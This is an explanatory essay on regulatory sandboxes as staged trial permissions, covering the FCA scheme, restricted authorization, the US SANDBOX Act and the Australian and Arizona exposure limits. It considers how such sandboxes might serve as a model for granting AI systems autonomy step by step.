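# Regulatory sandboxes as limited trial permission before full authorization, and their use for granting autonomy to AI systems

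## What a regulatory sandbox is and where the idea came from

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets a firm test a new product on real customers, under supervision, for a set time and within limits the two agree on beforehand. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, opened the first one in 2016. Dozens of countries have since copied it, mostly for financial technology ("fintech"). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires member states to set up sandboxes for artificial intelligence.

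A regulatory sandbox responds to a circular problem in licensing. A firm needs a licence before it may serve customers, but before granting one, the regulator wants to know whether customers understand the product, how often it goes wrong, and who loses money when it does. The regulator can look at firms that already sell the product if it is familiar, but if it is new, nobody has the evidence and the firm cannot legally collect it without a licence.

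The scheme's founding document, the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), describes the problem firms faced. An unlicensed firm had to apply for authorization, and bear possibly significant one-off costs, before it could find out whether anyone wanted its product or whether the product put customers at serious risk. The problem was milder for licensed firms, which could launch but did not know how the FCA would react and feared enforcement action afterwards.

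A regulatory sandbox splits permission into two stages so that a firm can gather evidence before the regulator decides on full authorization. The first stage is a trial permission, which allows the regulated activity only within the limits of a test. Full authorization may follow, allowing the firm to carry on the activity at any scale under the ordinary rules. A regulator that would never let a firm offer an untested savings product to a million people may reasonably let five hundred try it, because a mistake would harm far fewer people and the trial would produce some of the missing evidence.

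### From clinical trials to financial products

In 2014 George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Mark Walport, for a report on the future of financial technology. The Government Office for Science published it as *FinTech Futures* in March 2015. Walport took his model from medicine. Doctors cannot know how a new drug works in patients until some patients have taken it, and new financial products raise the same difficulty. He proposed that firms pilot these products with actual customers much as drug companies run clinical trials, with ethical approval, an agreed protocol, "provisional licensing" and close oversight by the regulator.

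The word "sandbox" appears only near the end of Walport's report, in a chapter on technology for regulators. He suggested learning from Phase III trials, the large final trials before a drug regulator decides on approval, and having regulators monitor "sandboxes" in which innovators could experiment with "virtual environments or real people". So the term covered both simulated and live tests from the start.

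Osborne took up the recommendation in that month's Budget, and the FCA was charged with developing such a system, according to a UK government case study, *Science advice driving innovation* (2025). According to a 2015 Treasury answer, however, the FCA would only "investigate the feasibility" of a sandbox, working with the Treasury and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the HM Treasury*, 2015). In November 2015 the FCA reported that a sandbox was feasible, though EU law at the time restricted which requirements it could relax.

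The FCA adopted only part of the clinical trial model. It kept something like the protocol, in that the firm and the regulator agree in advance on the test parameters, outcome measures, reporting and safeguards, and the firm writes a final report. But the FCA's step-by-step plan for a test has no stage for ethical approval, and informed consent is only one of several possible safeguards. The plan also doesn't call for a comparison group, which drug trials use to separate the drug's effect from other influences on patients. The FCA's design is arguably closer to a small, closely watched product launch than to a scientific experiment, which limits what anyone can infer from a successful test.

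Sources differ slightly on when the sandbox opened. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA's regulatory sandbox opens to applications* (2016) dates the FCA's announcement to 9 May 2016, while the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) reports that the scheme took effect and opened to applications in June. Firms had until 8 July to apply for the first round.

### What the FCA meant by it, and what it wanted

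The FCA defined its sandbox in 2015 as a "safe space" where businesses can test new products, services, business models and ways of delivering them "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". As "immediately" and "all" imply, some of those consequences still apply during the test and others are only postponed. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* web page now describes the scheme as "not regulatory exempt". Anyone carrying out a regulated activity needs the appropriate authorization or registration first, even if the FCA then restricts that permission to the test.

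Other definitions put more emphasis on exemption. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for governments, describes sandboxes as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time" that typically involve a temporary waiver or some other flexibility in the rules. The legal scholars Buckley, Arner and colleagues describe them as testing environments that temporarily free fintech companies from certain licensing requirements. Countries use both approaches, and the choice has legal consequences, but a narrow licence and a narrow exemption both let a firm run a supervised, time-limited test under agreed limits and safeguards. From here on, "regulatory sandbox" refers to either arrangement.

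The FCA's chief purpose in setting up the sandbox was to promote competition, although the comparison with clinical trials might suggest that it was to find out which products are safe. The press release *Financial Conduct Authority's Project Innovate celebrates first anniversary* (2015) lists the FCA's three operational objectives: to protect consumers, to protect the integrity of the financial system, and to promote effective competition in consumers' interests. The FCA justified the sandbox by the competition objective, arguing that new firms with new products put pressure on established ones and that uncertainty about the rules was keeping new firms out.

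The 2015 report listed four benefits:

- less time, and perhaps less cost, in getting an idea to market
- easier access to investment
- more products tested, and so potentially more products launched
- a chance for the FCA to work with firms on consumer safeguards before a product reaches a mass market.

Only the last is directly about safety. For the first two, the report gave figures from medicine. A study of medical technology suggested that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue. Work on biopharmaceutical companies suggested that it can lower a firm's valuation by about 15%. The FCA therefore took both the sandbox's design and the economic case for it from medicine, and had no comparable estimate for financial firms.

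The FCA treated consumer protection mainly as a condition on the scheme. It accepted that live tests could harm customers, said this risk needed careful management, and wanted testing kept small enough not to endanger the financial system. When the scheme opened, the FCA's acting chief executive, Tracey McDermott, said in *Financial Conduct Authority's regulatory sandbox opens to applications* (2016) that supporting innovation was "an essential part of our role in promoting competition". The emphasis has changed little since. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, which covers 2025, lists supporting growth first among the priorities from the current strategy.

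This history matters to anyone who wants to adapt the design for another purpose. Among its "indicators of success" for the first year, the FCA counted firms that were heading for a wider launch and firms that had attracted investment. It also counted compliance with its standard safeguards, so it did take harm into account. But a regulator mainly worried about danger would want to know how many unfit products the tests had caught, and would be somewhat suspicious of a scheme that caught none. The FCA would presumably reply that helping firms launch and preventing harm support each other, since a firm that talks to its regulator early builds a safer product. That is plausible for a firm that wants to comply and lacks only guidance, but less obviously true when nobody, including the firm, knows how the product will behave.

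### Things that resemble a regulatory sandbox

Programmers used the term first. In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without affecting anything outside it. Web browsers run pages in one, and AI developers use them to test software agents. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, real people can lose real money, and the limits only cap how much. The limits are also enforced differently. A computing sandbox uses technical barriers, which hold as long as the engineering does. A regulatory sandbox may have no such barrier, so a firm that has agreed to a limit of five hundred customers may be kept to it only by the prospect of trouble with the regulator. Work with AI systems may involve both kinds of sandbox at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

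The FCA has added to the confusion by running a second scheme with a similar name, the *Digital Sandbox*. This is an online platform where firms can build and try out early versions of products using more than 300 data sets, which are synthetic, public or stripped of identifying details. Projects usually last 3 to 12 months and need no trial permission. The FCA piloted the platform in 2020 and made it permanent in August 2023. It resembles the "virtual sandbox" that the FCA proposed in 2015 and then expected industry to build. No customers take part, so none can be harmed, but firms also can't learn how customers react. The newer "Supercharged Sandbox" adds AI tools, but it too is for building and experimenting and does not involve a live market test.

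An innovation hub only advises firms on how the rules apply to their plans. The FCA opened a hub in 2014, before it had a sandbox, and now offers this kind of help under the name Innovation Pathways. The Australian company moneyGPS used the service to learn how UK rules would treat its digital guidance product and whether it needed permission at all. The World Bank lists Germany among the countries that have a hub approach but no regulatory sandbox. A hub costs less to run than a sandbox and can help many more firms, but it cannot produce evidence from customers' use of a product.

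An ordinary pilot project is the arrangement most similar to a sandbox. A licensed bank that wants to try a new feature on two thousand of its customers can often do so under existing rules. The FCA therefore made "need for sandbox" one of its entry criteria in 2015, requiring applicants to show a genuine need to test within the scheme. The FCA's current guidance, *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, warns firms against applying for an endorsement when they do not need regulatory engagement. A pilot becomes a sandbox test when the firm needs something that only the regulator can give and the regulator has a say in the limits in return. By this standard, a technology company that releases a new AI feature to one per cent of its users is running a pilot, however careful it is, because it alone sets the limits and can lift them.

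### How far the model has spread

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions, four years after the FCA opened the first. Growth was fastest just before the count. In a November brief, the World Bank (2020) estimated that about 56% of the sandboxes dated from 2018 and 2019 and another fifth from the first half of 2020, and that 70% were in emerging and developing economies.

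More recent worldwide figures are larger but less precise. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, keeps a public database that started with over 200 initiatives in more than 100 jurisdictions, but these include advisory innovation offices as well as sandboxes. Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) gives a more precise figure for Europe, naming 19 EU countries, about 70% of the membership, that had a working fintech sandbox in 2024. The Datasphere Initiative's *Exploring the Sandbox Landscape in Asia* found sandboxes in more than 15 Asian countries and reports that finance remains the main field for sandboxes worldwide.

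None of this shows that sandboxes work. Governments copy one another for many reasons, including to look welcoming to start-ups, and Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on what sandboxes achieve.

### Autonomy, and the question it raises

The first worked example in the FCA's 2015 report is a firm with an algorithm that gives investment advice. In the sandbox, the firm offers the service to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers check the algorithm's advice before any trade goes through. The firm learns how people use the service and how the algorithm's judgement compares with a professional's. The test separately limits how many people are exposed and what the software can bring about before a person checks its advice.

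That second restriction is a limit on autonomy, which here means the range of actions an AI system may take without a human approving each one first. For example, an assistant that handles a household's bills could come in three versions. The simplest drafts a payment, and the owner logs in to the bank and sends it. A more capable version has access to the account and pays once the owner has tapped "approve". The third pays without asking, and it is the only one with any autonomy over payments. Moving from the first version to the second gives the assistant new powers over the account, but moving from the second to the third may only mean that the owner stops checking payments first, with no change to the software. Autonomy can also be partial, as when the owner lets the assistant pay known suppliers up to £50 but requires it to ask about everything else.

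Whoever grants such autonomy faces much the same problem as the financial regulator, who needs evidence that is hard to get without first giving permission. A year of approved payments shows how good the assistant's proposals are, but less about what happens when nobody is there to catch the bad ones. The direct way to find out is to let the assistant act alone. Sandboxes offer a worked-out way to do this in stages, with a trial permission, a cap on exposure, a selected group of participants, and an agreed way to end the test and decide what follows. The same elements might govern the gradual granting of autonomy to AI systems, but much depends on whether a small test predicts how a system will act with wider powers, and whether someone can stop the test before the harm exceeds the limits.

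## The legal forms a trial permission can take

A regulator gives a firm a trial permission when it allows a test that would otherwise be unlawful. If the firm could lawfully run the test anyway, the regulator may have given it useful help, such as advice or reassurance, but not permission. By this standard, only two of the four tools that the FCA set out for its sandbox in 2015 are trial permissions.

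### The FCA's four tools

UK law makes it a crime to carry on a regulated financial activity, such as giving investment advice, without authorization or an exemption. Restricted authorization lets an unlicensed firm carry on such an activity, but only up to the volumes in its testing plan. It is a real licence, so the FCA supervises the firm, and customers can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. The entry requirements are lighter than for a full licence, in proportion to the test. In the sandbox's first year, the FCA used this tool more than any other, because the vast majority of the start-ups it accepted needed a licence to test.

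A waiver is for a test that would break a particular FCA rule. The FCA can disapply or modify the rule for that firm only if two statutory conditions hold. First, complying with the rule must be unduly burdensome for the firm or must fail to achieve the rule's purpose. Second, the waiver must not adversely affect any of the FCA's objectives, one of which is consumer protection. So the FCA may refuse to waive even a very expensive rule if the expense comes from protecting consumers.

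The other two tools permit nothing new. Individual guidance is the FCA's reading of how existing rules apply to a test, and the FCA will not act against a firm that follows it. In a no-enforcement letter, the FCA promises to take no action over the test until the test ends or the FCA closes it. The FCA issues the letter only when it is reasonably satisfied that the test does not breach its requirements. The test would be just as lawful without the letter, which only protects the firm if the FCA changes its mind. That protection is still useful to a licensed firm that fears later enforcement.

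A regulator can ask for more in return for restricted authorization than for guidance. A firm cannot run its test if the FCA refuses restricted authorization, so the FCA can insist on limits, reports and an exit plan, whereas a firm refused guidance can go ahead at its own risk. Similarly, a company that lets software act without human approval needs a trial permission only where some law forbids the act. Where no law does, a regulator has no permission to grant in stages, although the system's owner can still withhold access to an account or a machine.

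None of the four tools fully protects a firm from customers' claims. The law firm RPC made this its main objection in *Built on sand?* (2015), published the day the plans came out. The ombudsman does not have to follow any arrangement between the firm and the FCA, so a firm could do exactly what the FCA allowed and still have to pay compensation. RPC wanted "safe harbours" from liability. For customers, though, the ombudsman's independence looks more like a safeguard, because it is the one check on the test that the firm and the regulator cannot negotiate away.

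A waiver can shift part of the risk onto customers, who have no say in the waiver. The UK's compensation scheme pays customers when a financial firm fails and cannot meet their claims. If the FCA has waived the relevant rule, the scheme covers a customer only where the firm has breached the general law, for instance by negligence.

### Borrowed licences and outright exemptions

The FCA also considered forms that it could not provide by itself, including one in which start-ups would test under another company's licence. UK law lets a licensed firm take responsibility for "appointed representatives", which can then carry on some regulated activities without a licence of their own. The FCA suggested that the industry set up a non-profit "sandbox umbrella" company to do this for start-ups. The umbrella company would decide whether a start-up was ready to test and then monitor it, while the FCA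 supervised the umbrella company. The FCA expected this to be faster and simpler for start-ups than restricted authorization. But the FCA might have seen less of the tests, and firms that wanted to underwrite insurance or manage investments could not have used this route.

The most generous form would have been an exemption from financial regulation for firms while they were testing. The FCA concluded that this was not feasible, because EU law required many kinds of firm to hold an authorization. It also noted that customers would lose access to the compensation scheme and, in most cases, the ombudsman. The FCA's regular powers would not apply, and some firms might use the exemption as cover for unauthorized business.

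These last two drawbacks are a reason to prefer a narrow licence to a narrow exemption, even where both would allow the same test. A regulator can demand information from a firm it licenses, tighten the restrictions or withdraw the licence. It has only those powers over an exempt firm that the exemption provides, so whoever drafts the exemption has to anticipate every power the regulator might need.

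### From application to the first customer

Suppose a start-up has built software that recommends investments and wants to try it on a few hundred people. It needs a licence, so it applies to the sandbox. The current timetable is in the FCA's guidance for applicants.

The start-up fills in an online form about its product, how it meets the admission criteria, and its testing plan. The sandbox team aims to decide within two to three weeks whether the application should go further. If the team decides against it, the FCA closes the application without detailed feedback, and the start-up cannot appeal. Otherwise, a panel of senior FCA decision makers considers the application, probably after asking for more information, and aims to accept or reject it within 8 to 12 weeks.

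Once accepted into the sandbox, the start-up gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare its test activities and seek the legal tool it needs, but it cannot yet advise anyone. For restricted authorization, it has to apply separately to the FCA's authorizations department through a process tailored to sandbox firms. The FCA gives no target time for this step and says the time depends on the quality of the application. Once it has the authorization, the start-up should typically be ready to begin testing within three months.

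The stages with a target add up to between 14 and 19 weeks. The authorization itself has only the statutory deadline for new firms, which has been six months for a complete application and 12 for an incomplete one. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Treasury confirms reforms to FSMA statutory deadlines* (2026) reports that the government will cut these to four and ten months. If the FCA took the full six months to decide a complete application and the start-up then needed three months to get ready, the first customer would arrive a little over a year after the start-up first applied. The test would then normally last about six months.

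That is a maximum, and the FCA intended restricted authorization to be quicker to get than ordinary authorization. Still, a start-up that hopes mainly to save time may be disappointed.

### The model: new banks before they open

The FCA modelled restricted authorization on "mobilisation", a stage that already existed for new banks. A bank needs staff, computer systems and suppliers before it can open, but investors and suppliers hesitate to commit to a company that may never get a licence. During mobilisation, the bank finishes setting up after regulators have authorized it with restrictions. According to the Bank of England's *How banks are authorised in the UK*, many start-up banks choose this route.

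The Bank of England allows a bank in the mobilisation stage to hold only £50,000 of deposits in total. The stage should last no more than 12 months, and the bank must apply to leave it at least three months before the end. On entry, the regulators give the bank a list of conditions it must meet to leave.

Mobilisation tests whether a company can finish building a bank. It has so few depositors that it yields almost no evidence about customers, but deposit accounts are already familiar. The FCA took over the legal form, a real licence with restrictions the regulator can later lift, and used it to find out how an unfamiliar product works in practice. What such a test has to show is much harder to specify in advance than what a new bank still has to build, because regulators have already seen many banks.

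### Requirements the FCA could not relax

Both kinds of trial permission had limits. The FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law, which covered much of finance. EU law also set entry requirements for some firms, such as minimum capital, and restricted authorization could not relax them. Payment and e-money firms came under separate legislation and could use neither waivers nor restricted authorization, although small ones already had a lighter registration regime. The UK has since left the EU and is moving the rules it inherited into its regulators' own rulebooks, which should let the regulators waive more of them. The EU's AI Act similarly restricts its sandboxes from relaxing other laws.

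Some firms could not meet even the conditions for a small test. The FCA found that several firms wanted to underwrite insurance themselves, which meant becoming authorized insurers, and that many could not meet the initial requirements. They could instead become intermediaries and have an established insurer underwrite the policies. Firms that wanted to run a multilateral trading facility, a venue where buyers and sellers trade financial instruments, had a similar problem because they needed substantial capital and systems that had passed demanding stress tests. Banks also refused accounts to a number of sandbox firms, and the FCA noted that a firm without a bank account might not qualify for authorization.

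An insurer's risk does not shrink in proportion to its number of customers. A company with two hundred policies can face one claim larger than all its premiums, and it has few other policies over which to spread the loss. Requiring a national insurer's capital seems excessive for a test this small, but it may be what ensures that such a claim gets paid. The FCA's alternative, letting the start-up test the product while an established insurer carried the risk, seems reasonable. The start-up learned how to sell insurance this way, but the test did not show whether it could safely provide insurance itself.

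The UK government plans a new form of trial permission, the provisional licence, partly to help firms enter the market. HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* describes it as suited to early-stage firms that would otherwise struggle to qualify in a reasonable time. The licence would generally last up to 18 months, according to A&O Shearman's *UK provisional licences authorisation regime* (2025). Macfarlanes' *The FCA's provisional licenses authorisation regime* explains that the FCA would still assess applicants against the usual conditions, but would adjust its judgement to their stage of development. It would also expect each firm to show that it could wind down in an orderly way if it never gained full authorization. Livermore (2026), a Treasury minister, said in the written answer *Financial Services* that the scheme needs primary legislation. The scheme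 is meant for firms that the FCA authorizes. The Prudential Regulation Authority authorizes insurers, and introduced a separate mobilisation stage for them at the end of 2024.

The sandbox guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued in 2016 give examples of requirements it might relax for a test, including minimum paid-up capital, management experience, board composition and track record. A second list covers requirements it would maintain: keeping customer information confidential, handling customers' money properly, preventing money laundering, and having honest people in charge.

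The requirements on the first list mostly concern how large and established a firm is, which a start-up can do little about. Those on the second concern how it treats people and whether it is honest, and a small firm can meet them as well as a large one. The FCA could in principle divide requirements the same way by deciding case by case. But with a published list, applicants know beforehand what they can ask for, and a persuasive firm will find it harder to bargain away a protection that the regulator would normally keep. However, someone has to draw up the list before seeing the products, and capital is on the flexible list even though it is one of the main protections for an insurer's customers.

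### No-action letters in the United States

The FCA compared its no-enforcement letter to the no-action letter policy that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was then developing. In a no-action letter, an agency's staff state that they do not intend to recommend enforcement over the conduct described. US agencies, notably the Securities and Exchange Commission, have issued such letters for decades.

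The CFPB sent its first no-action letter in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender whose automated model used applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. Federal law forbids discrimination in lending, and the legal worry was that using education might disadvantage some racial groups even if no one intended it to. The letter did not change that law. If the model discriminated, Upstart was still breaking the law, and a rejected applicant could still sue.

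In return, Upstart agreed to share data on its lending, and in 2019 the CFPB reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. So an agency can obtain evidence without granting any permission, if the firm values reassurance enough to share data for it. This works only for conduct that is already arguably lawful, because an agency cannot honestly use such a letter for a test that plainly breaks a rule.

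### The SANDBOX Act

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) makes it hard to distinguish a trial permission from ordinary deregulation. The bill, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for waivers of federal rules that impede an AI product or service. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse if it is not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

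The waivers could cover almost any rule of any federal agency, including rules that Congress expressly ordered the agency to write. A company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), naming each rule it wanted waived and explaining why the benefits outweighed the risks. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. Within 14 days the director sends the application to the agency responsible for the rule.
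2. The agency has 90 days, which it can ask to extend once by 30, to approve or refuse. If it misses the deadline, the director presumes that it has no objection.
3. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns and can then approve the waiver.
4. The waiver takes effect once the company has signed a written agreement with the director and the agency on how it will reduce the risks.

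The company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and disclose publicly that it was taking part. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years.

The director could also propose waivers without waiting for a company to ask, and any company could then apply to use them. If an agency rejected such a proposal, OSTP could appeal and then decide its own appeal (Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). Every year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, which Congress could adopt through a fast procedure that needs only simple majorities.

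The bill's waivers would be trial permissions in legal form, because they would allow conduct that is otherwise unlawful. They would lift licensing requirements as well as penalties, and would protect a company even when the agency was sure that its conduct broke the rule. This goes further than no-action letters, although Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI* describes the bill as a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion, which makes it sound like a collection of such letters.

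Critics say the SANDBOX Act uses trial permission to disguise deregulation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in its September 2026 report, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. The consumer group Public Citizen warns that companies with unsafe tools could get "hall passes" from the rules meant to protect the public. *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* (Goodwin, 2025) argues that the White House would grant exemptions one company at a time with little oversight, which invites political favouritism. A coalition letter on the website of the WGA, the screenwriters' union, objects that applicants would drive the risk assessments and that agencies would not have to consult the people at risk.

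Some critics of the SANDBOX Act support sandboxes in general. In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, Nabil (2025) argues that a sandbox should help agencies learn how their rules fit new technology. He finds that the bill concentrates on job creation instead, and that its waivers are too broad and last too long.

Cruz told a Senate hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else", according to Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release for the bill, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he argues that developers need room to build while reducing risks to health and consumers. The release adds that regular reports on waivers would help Congress make better rules.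 The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the process to a clinical trial in which the regulations are the medicine, and the trial would show which rules protect people and which only get in the way.

Cruz is right that much of the law would stay in force. Kraus notes that the programme could not waive federal statutes or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax a regulation that makes lenders explain why they turned down a credit application, which is difficult with some AI models. But a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires lenders to give reasons, so waiving the regulation would not remove that duty.

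The claim of "same laws as everyone else" is harder to defend, because a waiver lets one company ignore a rule that binds its competitors. The promise about lawsuits is also less certain than it sounds. If a consumer's claim depends on showing that the company broke the waived rule, a court would have to decide whether that rule still applied to the company.

### What makes a waiver bounded

Each waiver under the bill would apply only to a named rule and company, under written terms. The charge of "unfettered" deregulation in the full title of the Center for American Progress report is therefore too strong for a single waiver, but it is more accurate for the waivers that the director proposes. If any company can apply to use one of these, and dozens do so for ten years, the result would be hard to distinguish from repeal.

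The more important limit for a trial is on exposure, and the bill is vague about it. Companies could offer products "on a limited basis", but no clause caps the number of customers or the money at stake. Companies would only have to report how many consumers they had. An agency could ask for a cap in the written agreement, but it would have little leverage if it had missed its deadline or the director had already overruled it.

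The bill also narrows the risks that the agency must weigh in its review. It defines a risk of economic damage as a risk of "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". An AI model that wrongly refused thousands of mortgages would do no physical harm to anyone's property, so the agency would have to treat the refusals as an unfair or deceptive practice or disregard them.

It also matters who can refuse a waiver. The FCA may waive only its own rules, and only if doing so does not compromise its objectives. If a waiver goes wrong, the FCA has to deal with the injured customers. Under the bill, the final decision on waiving a car safety rule or a lending rule would go to a White House office that enforces neither and whose programme has the statutory purpose of encouraging AI development. There is a case for letting companies appeal, because an agency can be too protective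 of its own rules, but it is a better case for appeal to a neutral body than to an office with an interest in granting waivers.

Stopping a test early would also be difficult. The director could revoke a waiver if the company broke the written agreement, but only after giving it at least 30 days to fix the breach. The bill contains no separate power to stop a company that keeps to its agreement but harms people anyway. With an unfamiliar product, this is the most worrying case, because nobody can write terms against a danger they have not foreseen. The FCA, by contrast, intended to reserve the right to close a trial even when it had promised not to take enforcement action.

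Trial permissions also differ in what happens when they expire. A bank in mobilisation must meet its conditions within a year or give up its plans. Under the bill, the director must renew a waiver on request unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaking its agreement and cannot correct this. Renewal does not depend on the test results. The yearly list for Congress has a similar weakness. It is supposed to identify rules that companies have safely done without, but the evidence would come largely from the companies' own reports, and the bill does not require anyone to compare these companies with similar ones that followed the rules.

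Most of these gaps could be fixed while keeping a federal sandbox. The bill could require an exposure limit in every agreement, let the responsible agency suspend a test immediately when people are getting hurt, and make renewal depend on results. Supporters might object that these changes would make the waivers less attractive to companies. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*, which favours the bill, describes sandboxes as promising partly because total, permanent deregulation is often politically unpopular. But a temporary waiver is easier to accept than repeal only if it can actually be ended.

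## Limits on customer exposure: what they bound and what they leave open

An exposure limit caps how much a test can put at risk while nobody yet knows how well the product works. Regulators use five kinds:

- a maximum number of customers
- a maximum amount of money, per customer or in total
- a maximum duration
- a restriction to certain types of customer, such as professional investors
- a restriction on what the product can bring about before a person has checked it.

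Only the restriction on unchecked actions limits autonomy. If the only limit were a cap of a hundred customers, an automated adviser could still invest all of those customers' savings without anyone checking its choices.

Most tests combine several limits. Australia and Arizona set the main figures in law for every firm, while the FCA negotiates them with each firm.

### Fixed limits in Australia and Arizona

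The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial firms, opened its sandbox in December 2016. Instead of applying, a start-up notified ASIC, waited 14 days and could then test certain services without a licence, as long as it stayed within the exemption's limits. According to ASIC's announcement (2016), no other major jurisdiction allowed this. The legal text (ASIC, 2016) capped the number of retail clients at 100. Retail clients are broadly ordinary consumers, as opposed to the professional or wealthy investors that Australian law calls wholesale clients.

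In September 2020 the government replaced this scheme with an "enhanced" sandbox, which covers more services and lasts twice as long. Firms must now show that their service is new and that its benefits to the public outweigh the harm. The Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2019) kept a cap of 100 retail clients for each financial service, but the final version dropped it, as Clifford Chance's *Australia's enhanced fintech sandbox* (2020) points out. The monetary limits remain, and ASIC's *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox* explains how firms should count them.

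Arizona's sandbox gives firms limited access to the state's market without a full state licence, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Welcome To Arizona's Regulatory Sandbox*. The Arizona Legislature's *41-5605. Scope* sets the limits, which the attorney general can raise for a firm with adequate capital, risk management and oversight.

| | Australia, 2016 | Australia, since 2020 | Arizona |
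|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 retail clients | No cap | 10,000, or 17,500 for stronger firms |
| Money per customer | A$10,000 per product, or A$50,000 of insurance cover | A$10,000 for certain products; loans under A$25,000 | Loans: $50,000 in total. Transfers: $25,000 in total, or $50,000 for stronger firms |
| Money in total | A$5 million | A$5 million | No cap |
| Duration | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months |

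The schemes limit quite different things. In principle, an Arizona lender could lend $50,000 to each of 10,000 people, or $500 million in all. An Australian firm has to stop at A$5 million, but the number of clients this covers depends on the product. The firm would reach the limit with 500 clients investing A$10,000 each, or with 100,000 clients investing A$50 each, which is ten times Arizona's normal cap on customers.

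A firm in Arizona can also ask for a higher customer cap or a longer test while it seeks a licence. Under the Arizona Legislature's *41-5608. Discretionary allowances*, the attorney general can grant this for up to a year, and the firm must then report every three months on its efforts to get the licence. The conditions for a higher cap therefore concern the firm's finances, management and plans. The statute does not require good test results, although the attorney general may well ask how the test has gone.

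### What the figures count

A limit on customer exposure can leave out much of the possible loss, depending on what it counts. The original Australian scheme counted an insurance policy at the sum insured. The current one counts the premiums, so a policy that costs A$500 and covers A$500,000 uses A$500 of the firm's A$5 million limit. For policies sold to retail clients, an authorized insurer has to issue the policy and pay the claims, which reduces the risk from this gap.

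Limits on duration leave a similar gap. An Australian firm can make loans of up to four years under an exemption that lasts two. If it makes a four-year loan in its final month and then closes, it must maintain its compensation arrangements and stay in the complaints scheme for only 12 months. The borrower could have almost three years of repayments left after that.

Compensation may also not cover clients' full losses. A firm ordinarily has to hold professional indemnity insurance to protect clients against losses from its breaches. ASIC considers this insurance adequate only if it covers at least A$1 million, both for a single claim and for all claims together. A firm that reached its A$5 million limit and lost the full amount through bad advice could therefore have insurance for only a fifth of the loss.

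A firm that exceeds a limit automatically loses its exemption and is then providing financial services without a licence. That penalty is severe, but it can be enforced only if someone notices the breach. The Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), led by Maha El Dimachki, found that firms had no duty to report during a test. When ASIC asked for progress reports anyway, it received none. ASIC had warned in 2017 that it would not monitor or supervise these firms because they would be unlicensed. The FCA, by contrast, supervises firms that test under restricted authorization.

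With fixed limits, firms know the terms in advance, all get the same ones, and the regulator needs few staff. In early 2026, ASIC had four people to run the sandbox and advise innovative firms. But a single set of limits suits some products badly. The Law Council of Australia told the review that the A$5 million and A$10,000 limits were too restrictive to attract a broad range of firms. ASIC had accepted only 19 of 103 applicants since 2020, though most of the rejected applications were incomplete, so the limits alone do not explain the low number.

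El Dimachki recommended that ASIC set terms for each firm, as many regulators abroad do, and that firms report on their tests. In its *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (September 2026), the Australian Government agreed to pursue repeal of the current scheme so that ASIC can design a more flexible one. The existing limits apply until Parliament changes the law.

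### The FCA's four approaches to protecting customers

The FCA has no standard cap on customer exposure, so the only limits are the volumes in each firm's testing plan. The FCA's report on the sandbox's first year gives no customer numbers for any test, so outsiders cannot tell how large the tests were or how much evidence they could have produced.

Before opening the sandbox, the FCA considered four ways of protecting the customers in a test:

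1. **Informed consent.** As in a clinical trial, firms test only on customers who have agreed to take part after learning of the risks and the compensation available.
2. **Case-by-case terms.** The firm proposes what it will tell customers and how it will protect and compensate them, and the FCA decides whether this is enough.
3. **Ordinary rights.** Customers can complain to the ombudsman and claim on the compensation scheme, just as they can with any other authorized firm.
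4. **Full compensation.** The firm promises to make good every loss, including investment losses, and shows that it has the capital to do so.

Full compensation protects customers best, since they lose money only if the firm becomes insolvent. The FCA rejected it as a general rule because only large firms could afford it, and the FCA has a duty to promote competition. Customers who keep their ordinary rights bear no extra risk, but firms would have to pay fees to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme and cover any losses. The FCA thought informed consent suitable only for sophisticated customers, because others might not understand that they had limited rights.

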